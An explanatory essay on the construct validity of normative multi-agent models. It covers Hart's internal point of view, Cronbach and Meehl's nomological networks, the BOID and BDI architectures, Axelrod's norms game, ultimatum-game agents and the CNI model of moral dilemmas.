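# Can normative agent models represent autonomous moral reasoning? The question of construct validity

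## What are normative agents, moral autonomy and construct validity?

A normative agent is a software agent whose decision procedure contains norms and can take them into account. Researchers build such agents to simulate societies and to make machines that follow rules. Suppose a simulated driver stops at a red light, and the model's author writes that the agent "has internalised the norm". Anyone can check in the program's output that the driver stopped, but the internalisation is harder to find, and it is not obvious what would make the author's claim true.

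Quite different programs would make the car stop at a red light. The programmer may have written a single line that sets the car's speed to zero whenever the light is red. Or the program may compare the value of the time saved by running the light with the expected fine. Suppose the time is worth 2 units, the fine is 100 and the police catch 5 per cent of offenders. The expected fine is then 5, and the car stops. If the police catch only 1 per cent, the expected fine falls to 1 and the same program drives through. A more elaborate program could store "stop at red" as a standard, apply it to other cars as well as its own, and lower its rating of drivers who break it. Another might even derive the stop from the purpose of traffic lights, which is to let people cross the road without injury. If "internalised" covers all of these programs, a reader who is told that an agent has internalised a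 rule learns very little about how the agent works.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example, in a passage that Finnis quotes in *On Hart's Ways* (2007), to contrast two ways of looking at a red light. An onlooker can treat it as a sign that the cars will probably stop. For people who live under the rule, it is a signal for them to stop, and so a reason for stopping. Hart calls their attitude the internal point of view, which Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains as the acceptance of a rule. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes has the opposite attitude and obeys only to avoid punishment. Both kinds of people stop at the light, but those who accept the rule also criticise others for breaking it, and perhaps themselves too. They do not object when other people make such criticisms, and they use words like "ought" and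 "wrong". People do not react in these ways when someone departs from a mere habit.

However, people can accept a rule without finding it morally right. As Shapiro reads Hart, they may accept it out of long-term self-interest, out of tradition, or to do as others do, and a judge may apply the law for the salary. So a simulated driver with all of Hart's marks would represent a person who accepts the rule but might never have made a moral judgement about it.

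### Norms, obligations and the thing modelled

In an agent-based simulation, the researcher programs many agents, each with its own state and way of deciding, lets them interact, and observes what emerges at the level of the whole group, such as a traffic jam or a new convention. The target system is the part of the real world that the researcher wants to represent. In a traffic simulation, it might be the motorists of one city or motorists in general, and a model that represents the city's motorists well could be a poor model of motorists in general.

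A norm is a socially shared standard of conduct. The word can also mean a statistical average or typical pattern, but Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) set that meaning aside in their introduction to the field. If most drivers on a street exceed the limit, speeding is statistically the norm but may still breach the social norm. An obligation is more concrete than a norm because it prescribes what to do in given circumstances. For example, "stop here, now, at this light" is an obligation that falls under the norm "respect other people's right of way".

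A sanction is a penalty that other people impose on someone for breaking a norm, such as a fine or an angry blast of the horn. A fine and a robbery both leave a driver poorer, but only the fine is a sanction, because it is a response to a broken norm. A driver who does not see the fine as such a response will learn nothing from it about the norm.

*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, 2015) defines a normative system as one where norms play a role in the system's behaviour and normative concepts are needed to describe or specify it. The second condition helps distinguish the program that sets the speed to zero from the program that stores a standard and rates other drivers by it. The rule "if red, then speed zero" describes the first program completely without any normative words, but the second is much harder to describe without them.

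### Construct validity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced the problem of unobservable properties decades before simulation researchers. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what test authors should investigate before publishing a test. The usual check was to compare the test with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. For example, a multiple-choice spelling test can be compared with dictation. This works as long as everybody trusts the criterion, but nobody had a trusted criterion for anxiety or rigidity. A psychiatrist may rate a patient as "rigid" after seeing him straighten a desk blotter, but that rating is hardly better evidence than an item on the test.

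*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure represents the construct its author claims it measures.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one). This is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because it could equally measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disturb his thinking, and .68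 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score highest on average, and psychopathic personalities lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety rests on all these findings together, including the lack of correlation where theory predicts none.

Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws behind such a pattern a nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* traces "nomological" to Greek and translates it as "lawful". The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs. At least some of them must involve observables for the construct to be scientifically acceptable. Within those limits, a construct's position in the network determines its meaning. Temperature, for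 example, was first judged by touch. The mercury column roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it gave more regular melting points. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then touch, the original criterion, had become a rather poor indicator of temperature.

Much of this also applies to a word like "internalised". Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Anyone who claims construct validity therefore has to publish the theory along with the data. A failed prediction may be the fault of the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl also held that, strictly, one validates a way of drawing inferences from a test, not the test itself. The traffic simulation,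 for example, might support conclusions about the length of queues but not about conscience.

They doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to set bounds on it. For example, if theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 36 per cent (.60²) is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, which would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

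### Convergent and discriminant validity

Measures can also agree for reasons unrelated to the construct. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore require both convergent validity, meaning that different measures of one construct agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different constructs do not correlate too strongly. To check both, the researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

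One of their examples comes from a study of schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. The children judged one another's character and took a word-association test that scored the same traits. Classmates' judgments of honesty correlated with some of the other measures as follows.

| Other measure | Correlation with honesty as judged by classmates |
|---|---|
| Courtesy, judged by classmates | .74 |
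| Honesty, word-association test | .12 |
| Courtesy, word-association test | .14 |
| School drive, word-association test | .15 |

If both methods measured honesty, the two honesty scores should agree better than any other pair of scores in the table. They agree less than classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy do, and slightly less than honesty measured by one method and school drive measured by the other. Children probably rated classmates they liked well on everything. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings would find consistent scores labelled "honesty" and could easily assume that they measured honesty.

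A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske cite R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, and on the whole they correlated more strongly with subtests of mental alertness. That left little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. A measure of moral reasoning would have the same problem if its scores rose and fell with vocabulary.

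Psychology does not always meet these standards. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their constructs with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Methodologists are also still revising Campbell and Fiske's framework. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes an extension and lists unclear distinctions between trait and method among the problems that hinder the framework's modern statistical versions.

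### From tests to models

A model relates to a construct differently from a test. When a student takes an anxiety test, the anxiety is in the student and, if the theory is right, helps to cause the score. In the traffic simulation, no real driver's conscience causes anything. The modeller wrote the mechanism with some theory of drivers in mind, perhaps without noticing that it was a theory. The model's construct validity depends on whether that mechanism has the structure that a good theory ascribes to people. The program may therefore misrepresent the theory, or it may faithfully represent a false one.

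Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people as they take a test, because a low mathematics score means something different if the students misread the questions. This kind of study is easier with a hand-written model, because the modeller can read the code, switch off a component and run the simulation again. Correlations, however, are weaker evidence in a simulation. Campbell and Fiske's table requires people who differ from one another for reasons of their own, whereas simulated drivers differ only as far as the author and the rules of the simulation make them differ. A strong correlation among them may just reflect the author's assumptions.

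A model can also represent a property without having it, as a weather model represents rain without producing any. An author who writes that the agent "has internalised the norm" may mean only that it represents drivers who have. The model can be valid in that sense even if the agent has no subjective experience and values nothing. The claim that a machine can make moral decisions in its own right is stronger and will probably need a different kind of evidence.

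### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" has at least three senses in this literature, and a claim that is true in one can be false in another.

In the most modest sense, autonomy is independence, meaning that the agent acts without outside control. Boella and colleagues mention computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's "weak" notion of agency, which rests on flexible autonomous action of roughly this kind. A car that drives without a remote operator is independent in this sense, even if its program forces it to brake at red lights.

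Designers of normative agents often also want the agent to be able to break rules. Some architectures, such as BOID, keep obligations separate from desires so that the agent can put either first. The driver that runs a red light whenever the time saved is worth more than the fine can already break rules, but it is hard to see anything moral in its calculation.

Moral autonomy means acting on principles one accepts as one's own. The developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied how children come to reason autonomously, and self-determination theory, a later theory of motivation, describes how fully a person has accepted a norm as her own. A morally autonomous driver stops at a crossing because she agrees that the people on it have a claim on her. She might edge over the stop line to let an ambulance through for the same kind of reason.

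A closely supervised soldier can have moral autonomy with very little independence. It is less clear whether moral autonomy requires the ability to break rules. Some principled people could not bring themselves to be cruel, and few would call them less autonomous for it. But an agent that can never break a rule cannot act on its own judgement when the rule is bad. Moral autonomy therefore seems to require the ability to depart from external rules, but not necessarily the ability to betray one's own principles.

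### Neumann's question

Martin Neumann (2010) asked in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* how far the architectures of normative agents represent the internalisation of norms as psychologists and sociologists understand it. He treated this as a question of construct validity, and it led him to the harder question of whether such agents can represent people who reason morally for themselves.

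He had in mind agents whose basic design a programmer writes by hand. Language models, which learn from very large collections of human writing to continue a text, raise his question in a different way. When a user describes a moral dilemma, such a model can produce a verdict and give reasons for it, using the "ought" and "wrong" that Hart counted among the marks of acceptance. Researchers also use these models to stand in for people in simulations. No programmer wrote the norms in line by line, so reading the code will not settle what produces the verdict. The training text is also full of people reasoning about right and wrong, so one would expect a fluent moral argument both from a system that responds to moral considerations and from a system that has only picked up how people talk about them.

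## How does a normative agent decide what to do?

Among normative agents with hand-written rules, the simplest cannot break a norm because the programmer has already removed every plan that would violate it. More elaborate agents can weigh a norm against their goals, break it deliberately, and take into account the chance of being caught.

### Norms as built-in constraints

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed an idea they first presented in 1992. They imagined a building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Two robots on a collision course could appeal to a central controller or negotiate, but with so many robots, the appeals might overload the controller, and negotiation might delay the robots at every step. They proposed a social law instead. If every robot keeps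 to the right of the path, no two will collide head-on, and they can avoid these collisions without communicating.

In their general model, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which the law forbids it. A "transition function" takes the robot's present state, an action and the law in force, and returns the set of possible next states. If the law forbids the action in that state, the function returns the empty set. A forbidden action therefore has no outcome in the model, good or bad, and no legal plan contains it.

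The law also makes the other robots more predictable. If a planner has no information about the other cars at a junction, it has to allow for both a completed turn and a crash when it turns left. Given the traffic rules, it can expect to complete the turn.

However, a law can easily forbid too much. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also keep robots from reaching their goals. One of the traffic laws in the paper sends all the robots along a single winding route through every square of a grid, so on a grid of 100 by 100 squares a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. A better law, for when there are fewer robots than rows, gets each robot to its goal within 400 steps on the same grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do. They prove that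 finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

The designer solves this problem once, before the robots start, and the programmers then comply with the law. The robots have nothing to decide about it. If a crate blocks the right-hand side of the path, a robot cannot decide to pass on the left.

Odelstad and Boman (2004), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, bring the norm a little closer to the agent's own choice. Their example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid, each with a protected zone of nine squares around it. If a robot's zone does not yet overlap with another's, one norm forbids it to make a move that creates an overlap of two or three squares. The robot first works out which moves the norms permit and then takes the one it prefers, so it might pass up a rich square to the east for a poorer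 one to the north. The norms and the preferences are separate parts of the program, and the norms always take priority.

### The belief-desire-intention cycle

An agent that breaks a norm for a reason needs some way of representing reasons. Many designers took theirs from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Someone who has decided to take the 8.15 train does not keep comparing it with the car. The decision means she has to work out how to get to the station and can't see the dentist at eight. Intentions make people's behaviour more stable and save people with limited time a lot of thinking.

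In the early 1990s the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this theory into a logic and then into a design for software, known as BDI for beliefs, desires and intentions. Take a simulated driver who wants to be home by six and also wants to buy bread on the way. The program runs through the following cycle over and over:

1. It takes in new information and revises its beliefs. The radio reports that the bridge is closed.
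2. It selects goals from its desires in the light of those beliefs. The detour leaves no time for the baker's, so the driver drops the bread and keeps the goal of being home by six.
3. It chooses a plan for reaching the goal and commits itself to it. The driver now intends to take the tunnel.
4. It acts on the plan, observes the result and starts again. The driver keeps to the tunnel unless she gets home, comes to believe that she cannot get through, or finds some other reason to reconsider.

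The second step received surprisingly little attention. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) points out that Rao and Georgeff's original report contains goals but no desires. Desires can conflict with one another or be impossible to satisfy, whereas an agent should be able to achieve all its goals together. The agent therefore needs a way to turn desires into goals, and Dignum and colleagues also bring in the demands of other people at this step. The plain BDI driver has no component for such demands, so her programmer could only enter "obey the speed limit" as another desire or another belief about the world.

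### How BOID works

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added a component for obligations. Each of the four components (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) consists of rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". A belief rule might be "if it rains, the streets get wet", and an obligation rule might be "if this is a non-smoking area, do not smoke".

The program begins with a set of observations, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions to the set. Broersen and colleagues call the finished set an extension. A rule "if *a*, then *w*" is applicable when the set contains *a* and does not contain the negation of *w*. Each rule also has a number, and when several rules are applicable, the program applies the one with the lowest number. It passes over rules whose conclusion is already in the set. (The published definition omits this last condition. Read literally,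 it would have the program apply the same rule for ever, but the authors' description of the loop makes clear what they meant.)

In this basic version of BOID, the program never removes a conclusion within a round of deliberation. Once "smoke" is in the set, no rule that concludes "do not smoke" can apply, and vice versa. A rule's priority therefore depends only on how early it is applied. After each conclusion from the obligations, intentions or desires, the program returns to the belief rules, so the agent works out what would follow from an action before it commits itself. When no rule can add anything new, a planning component turns the result into actions.

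Take a diner who would like a cigarette after her meal in a restaurant where smoking is forbidden. She has no prior intentions, and her program contains five rules:

- **Belief 1:** if I am in this restaurant, I am in a non-smoking area.
- **Belief 2:** if I smoke, the people at the next table will be annoyed.
- **Obligation 1:** if I am in a non-smoking area, I do not smoke.
- **Obligation 2:** if I have annoyed people, I apologise.
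- **Desire 1:** if I have finished dinner, I smoke.

In both versions of the program, belief rules have the lowest numbers. In one version the desire comes next, and in the other the obligations do.

| Step | Desires before obligations | Obligations before desires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "in this restaurant", "finished dinner" | "in this restaurant", "finished dinner" |
| 1 | Belief 1 adds "non-smoking area" | Belief 1 adds "non-smoking area" |
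| 2 | Desire 1 adds "smoke" | Obligation 1 adds "do not smoke" |
| 3 | Belief 2 adds "neighbours annoyed" | Desire 1 is inapplicable because the set contains "do not smoke"; nothing new |
| 4 | Obligation 1 is inapplicable because the set contains "smoke"; Obligation 2 adds "apologise" | No rule can add anything |
| Result | She smokes and apologises | She does not smoke |

The two programs contain the same rules and differ only in the numbers. Broersen and colleagues call an agent selfish if its desires override its obligations, and social if the reverse is true. The selfish diner still has her obligations, and she still apologises because none of her desires conflicts with apologising.

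Four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders in which beliefs come first, and they call agents with these orders realistic. In their example, an unrealistic agent wants a long holiday but believes that it cannot get time off work. If the desire comes first, "holiday" enters the set and blocks the belief that there will be no holiday. The agent then plans a trip it cannot take, which they call wishful thinking.

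The rank of intentions also matters. Suppose the diner decided in the taxi that she would smoke after dinner, and her program ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. She is social by the definition, since her obligations override her desires. But her program adds "smoke" to the set because of her earlier decision, before it applies Obligation 1, so she smokes. Broersen and colleagues call agents that put prior intentions ahead of both obligations and desires "simple-minded" or stable. If her obligations came before her intentions, she would drop the plan on seeing the sign.

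Some conflicts require a more complicated version of the program. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he also has to tell Bob. That duty arises only after he decides, but it should affect his decision, because Bob may mind not being told far more than he minds the undone task. A program that resolves each conflict as soon as it arises cannot take this later duty into account. The full BOID architecture therefore allows rules to share a number, generates several complete extensions and uses a separate component to select one. In one extension Al does Bob's task, and in another he does Chris's and tells Bob.

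The paper lists several methods the program could use to choose between extensions, including a random draw and a preference for the extension that satisfies more desires. It identifies drawbacks in all of them and leaves the choice of method to later research. Two decades later, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) extended the architecture in *BOID* to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks its future goals.

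### Why keep obligations apart from desires?

Broersen and colleagues describe obligations as the most controversial part of their design, and a simpler program could have treated them as desires. One reason to give obligations a separate component is that the programmer can then represent a conflict between what the agent wants and what others demand of it. A program that stored both "smoke" and "do not smoke" as premises could derive any statement, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

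However, BOID does not strictly need two components to avoid this. An earlier conclusion blocks a later one even when both come from the same component, as with the desire to smoke and the desire to be healthy, another of the paper's examples. The separate component adds a record of where each demand came from, so the program can represent that a diner who smokes has broken a rule and not merely satisfied one desire instead of another.

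The component also answers an old objection to putting explicit norms into software, which is that a program does what its author designed it to do, so it already behaves ideally and has no use for an "ought". Broersen and colleagues reply with the computer scientist Frank Dignum's argument that autonomous agents can violate their obligations. An agent may want something else more strongly, or two norms may conflict, as when an honest answer would be impolite. It then has to be able to drop one obligation in favour of another. This is autonomy in the sense of being able to break rules, and critics doubt that it is anything more.

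Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, give a further reason for keeping different attitudes in different components. Someone may want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without wanting the pain. In some BDI logics, an agent that has a goal must also have as goals all the consequences it foresees, so a patient who aims to have a tooth filled must also aim to be in pain. In BOID, the pain enters the set as the conclusion of a belief rule and never becomes a desire. Similarly, a driver who must stop for an ambulance and expects this to make them late has no obligation to be late.

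### Agents that deliberate about norms

BOID starts from obligations that are already in the program. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberative Normative Agents*, wanted agents that can also discover that a norm exists, tell one another about it and decide whether to adopt it. The agent then has beliefs about the norm, and the norm can influence which goals it considers and which plans it chooses. Castelfranchi and colleagues argued that a society can benefit if its members sometimes break norms intelligently. Such a robot could recognise "keep right" as the rule of the building, follow it on most days and still go left round the crate.

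Dignum and colleagues separate norms from obligations in their design. Their norms are abstract and stable, and belong to a group or a role, such as university lecturer. Obligations usually arise from something the agent has done, like ordering a book, and the agent owes them to someone in particular. In their example, a software agent has to buy one copy of a book and may spend at most $50, but through a series of accidents it has committed itself to three sellers. It owes Amazon $40 but could probably cancel for a $10 fee. It has also won an eBay auction at $35, and a broker called El Cheapo has found a copy for $28.

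The agent would pay a different seller depending on which motive it followed. Paying El Cheapo would save the most money, because $28 plus the cancellation fee comes to $38, against $40 for paying Amazon and $45 for paying eBay and the fee. If the agent looks only at the penalties for breaking each obligation, it should pay Amazon, since the other two sellers charge no fee for withdrawal. But the agent also has a norm that it should keep its commitments where it can and put public ones first when they conflict. This norm favours eBay, because a buyer who fails to pay there loses reputation publicly. Each of the three obligations requires payment to a particular seller, whereas this norm only ranks the obligations.

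To combine the motives, Dignum and colleagues rank the possible situations separately for each motive. The ranking for obligations is based on the punishment the agent would suffer, and the ranking for norms on the benefit to society. The first stage of the program turns desires, obligations and norms into a consistent set of goals, and the second turns those goals into intentions. How much each ranking should count depends on the agent and the situation. For example, a buyer who doesn't expect to use eBay or El Cheapo again may choose Amazon after all. Dignum and colleagues call the general problem complex and difficult, and propose solutions only for some simple cases.

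In all these designs, the society that imposes the norm plays little active part. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre gave it a larger one in papers from 2003 onwards. Their agents treat the normative system as another agent, with beliefs and goals of its own, and try to predict its response. Before parking on a double yellow line, such an agent predicts whether anyone will notice, whether the authorities will count what they see as a violation, and whether they will impose the fine. It may park there at night, when no warden is about, or expect the warden to excuse a doctor on call. This captures a good deal of how people deal with the law, including Holmes's "bad man". It also means that an agent may obey a norm only because it expects someone to be watching.

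### When the norm is in the payoffs

A different tradition does not represent norms inside the agent. Neumann (2008), in *Homo Socionicus*, traces most simulations of norms to either artificial intelligence, with agents that have some inner structure, or game theory, which studies how one player's best choice depends on what others do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the classic game-theoretic model in 1986. He took a norm to exist to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting otherwise.

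Twenty players each get four chances to cheat, for instance in an exam. A player who cheats gains something and hurts everyone else a little. Anyone who sees the cheating can punish it, but loses something by punishing. Two numbers describe each player: boldness, which sets how readily she cheats, and vengefulness, which sets how readily she punishes. Successful players leave more offspring in the next generation, and unsuccessful ones leave none.

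Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with high vengefulness and low boldness, so a norm against cheating was in force. Two ended with moderate levels of both, and in the other two cheating was common and hardly anyone punished it. Axelrod explained all five by the same process. Punishment first makes cheating unprofitable. Once cheating is rare, players who still punish do worse than those who don't, because punishing lowers their own payoff. Vengefulness then declines, and cheating becomes profitable again. He then allowed players to punish those who had failed to punish a cheat. With this change, all five runs ended with high vengefulness and almost no boldness.

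This model can show how a norm might spread through a population or die out, which BOID cannot. But no player's program contains a rule against cheating. If cheating earns 3 points and each punishment takes away 9, a player gains by cheating as long as she can expect fewer than one punishment for every three offences. Selection favours bold players when punishment is rarer than that, and timid ones when it is more frequent. The driver who calculates the likely fine and runs the red light when the police are lax is a similar case.

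The two traditions partly overlap. Tennenholtz (1998) later looked for "stable" social laws, which a self-interested agent has no reason to break, so the designer does not have to assume that agents will obey. Neumann found newer models that combined features of both, and the later EMIL agents can pick up norms from what other agents do and say.

Even so, a researcher has to change different things to remove a norm in the agent and a norm in the payoffs. If the researcher deletes Obligation 1 from the obligations-first diner, she will smoke, even though nothing in her environment has changed. Axelrod's players have no such rule to delete, so the researcher would have to change the payoff for cheating or how readily the other players punish it.

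## Why is it not enough that a model reproduces behaviour?

A researcher checking a traffic simulation would normally start by comparing it with real traffic. She counts the cars waiting at a junction, runs the model and sees whether the simulated queue is as long. If it is too short, she can calibrate the model by adjusting a parameter, such as drivers' reaction time, until the lengths match. She can also try extreme conditions, such as a light that never turns green, to make sure that nothing absurd happens, and ask traffic engineers or local motorists whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

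Neumann did not want to replace any of these checks, but he noticed that modellers rarely examine their theories. Some, especially in economics, take a theory of behaviour for granted. Others build a model to find out whether a theory is consistent, or try to work directly from observations without a theory. Few justify their choice of theory or ask whether the program represents it correctly. Anyone who models the internalisation of norms needs to do both, because psychologists and sociologists have several competing theories of internalisation, and modellers cannot observe the mental process directly and copy it from the data.

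### Different mechanisms, same results

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how little a model's results can reveal about its mechanism. Households from two groups live on a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household would be content in a mixed street, their moves can produce almost completely separate districts. Nigel Gilbert compared several versions of this model in 2002 and could not tell them apart by their results, although they made different assumptions about the mechanism.

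Suppose households in one version of a segregation model count their immediate neighbours, and households in another go by the reputation of the whole district. If both versions produce the same map, a real city that matches one will also match the other. But a council that wants to reduce segregation needs to know which version is right, because a campaign to improve a district's reputation would not affect households that only count their neighbours.

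Neumann saw Gilbert's finding as a failure of discriminant validity, because models of different theories should give different results. He paired it with a 2001 comparison in which Matt Hare and Claudia Pahl-Wostl used two kinds of agent to represent the same real decision-makers. One kind was fully rational, and the other had "bounded" rationality, meaning it decided with limited information and computing power. The choice of agent significantly changed the simulation's results. Neumann saw this as a failure of convergent validity, because two representations of the same people should agree.

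The analogy with psychological tests is loose. Campbell and Fiske could expect two tests of honesty to agree because both were supposed to measure the same trait in the same children. Rational and boundedly rational agents embody rival theories of the same people, so when they produce different results, one theory may be wrong, and better data could show which. Gilbert's finding is more troubling for a modeller who relies on fit, because more data of the same kind would not help. But it is reassuring for a planner who only wants to know whether segregated districts will form, since the answer does not depend on the details.

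A model can also fit the data well but be built for the wrong problem. The simulation researcher Osman Balci calls this a type III error, to distinguish it from rejecting a valid result (type I) or accepting an invalid one (type II). For example, a researcher who wants to know why people obey a rule when nobody is watching might build a model of people who weigh the risk of a fine. The model could match the police records in every run without explaining why people obey unobserved.

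Neumann proposed asking which perspective on norms a model takes, instead of grading it on a scale from "correct" to "false". He cited a 1994 article on models in the earth sciences, in which Naomi Oreskes and colleagues warned that the notion of truth can mislead when the system is open. Nobody knows all the influences on such a system. A model of groundwater, for instance, might match the water level in every well because two of its errors cancel out. Under Neumann's approach, a model can still be plainly mistaken. For example, a program that only compares fines does not represent a theory of conscience, whether or not the theory is true.

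### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The value of values and norms in social simulation*, compared agents with values and agents with norms with real people in the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum of money, here 1,000 units. The proposer demands a share, and the responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about the money on offer would accept any positive amount, but people sometimes turn down as much as 40 per cent of the total.

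The human data came from five earlier studies and contained 5,950 demands and replies. In the first round, proposers demanded 562 units on average, and responders accepted 81 per cent of the demands. Mercuur and colleagues compared these figures with the behaviour of several kinds of agent:

- **Agents with values** care about wealth and fairness, and differ in how much weight they give each. More money always satisfies wealth better, while an equal split satisfies fairness best. An agent treats a rejection as perfectly fair but almost worthless in money.
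- **Agents with norms** do what they think others expect. A responder accepts anything up to the average of the demands it has seen. A proposer takes the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted, and demands the midpoint. If these were 700 and 500, it would demand 600.
- **Agents that learn to maximise money** choose a demand, or an upper limit on what they will accept, more often the more it has earned them so far.

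Mercuur and colleagues let the agents play until their behaviour settled, to represent what people have learned before they enter a laboratory. They then compared that behaviour with how people played in their first round.

| Players | Average demand | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 82% |
| Agents that learn to maximise money | 551 | 60% |
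| Agents with norms | 494 | 50% |

Only the agents with values fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both human averages, which ran from 547 to 576 for demands and from 76 to 85 per cent for acceptance. But Mercuur and colleagues had adjusted two settings to fit these averages: how much more the average agent valued wealth than fairness, and how widely agents differed in this. They tried about 80,000 combinations and kept the one that came closest. It is not very surprising that adjusting two settings could match two averages.

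The failures may be more informative. When Mercuur and colleagues varied the starting conditions of the agents with norms, the acceptance rate always ended near 50 or 100 per cent. A responder that accepts only demands up to the average will reject about half of them. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that people follow this rule in the first round.

Reproducing people's behaviour is much weaker evidence that they reject low offers because they value fairness. In the program, "fairness" is the name of a quantity that is highest at 500 and falls on either side. The same formula could describe someone who wants to look fair to the experimenter, or who finds an equal split easiest to defend. The agents would make the same choices if the programmer renamed the quantity "respectability". Mercuur and colleagues also mention reputation, since a responder might reject an offer to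 seem tough. The players in the studies were anonymous and met a new partner each round, but they could still have guarded their reputation out of habit.

Gilbert's problem also appeared in this study. Mercuur and colleagues tested mixed groups, in which some agents always followed values and others always followed norms. In the first round, a group of only value-following agents fitted the human data as well as a mixed group did. Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly, while their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered. Value-following agents cannot reproduce these changes because they never learn. Norm-following agents matched people's demands in almost every round but accepted offers far less often than people did. A mixed group, such as one with 10 norm-following agents out of 32, stayed within the human range in most rounds, but its acceptance rate did not recover after the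 fifth round as people's did.

Data from more rounds therefore helped to separate models that could not be separated using a single round. Even so, the mixed group's success depends on assuming that some people always follow norms and others always follow their values. Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking the fitted settings against separate data on how people's values vary and how many people act on norms. They also recommend interviewing players about their choices. People can misreport their reasons, but the average demand contains no information about reasons.

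### Consequences, norms and inaction

Moral psychologists have debated a similar problem in a statistical model of how people answer moral dilemmas. In one example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Researchers usually call the decision to push utilitarian, because it produces the best overall result, and the refusal deontological, because it respects a rule against killing. But a person may refuse simply because they dislike taking any action.

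*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate these possibilities. The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a comatose patient and give his organs to five other people, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, another surgeon is about to kill the patient and the participant can stop him, so a norm requires acting. The researchers also vary what is at stake for the five, so that acting does more good than harm in one version of each pair and more harm than good in the other.

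The model treats an answer as the outcome of up to three steps:

1. With probability *C*, the answer is the one with the better consequences.
2. If not, then with probability *N* it is the one that the norm favours.
3. If neither applies, the answer is inaction with probability *I*, and action otherwise.

If *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.6 and *I* = 0.5, consequences account for 25 per cent of the answers. Norms account for 60 per cent of the remaining 75 per cent, which is 45 per cent of the total. The last 30 per cent divide equally between action and inaction. The probability of inaction in each version is as follows.

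| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm forbids acting** | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* = 0.60 | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* = 0.85 |
| **Norm requires acting** | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* = 0.15 | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* = 0.40 |

A researcher has only the four proportions and must work backwards from them to *C*, *N* and *I*. The difference between the columns is *C*, which is 0.25 in both rows (0.85 − 0.60 and 0.40 − 0.15). The difference between the rows is 0.45, and dividing it by 1 − *C* gives *N* = 0.6. Any of the four cells then gives *I*.

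This calculation also shows how much a good fit can prove. With four proportions and three unknowns, the data can violate only one equation, which requires the difference between the columns to be the same in both rows. The model fits perfectly whenever this holds and the resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

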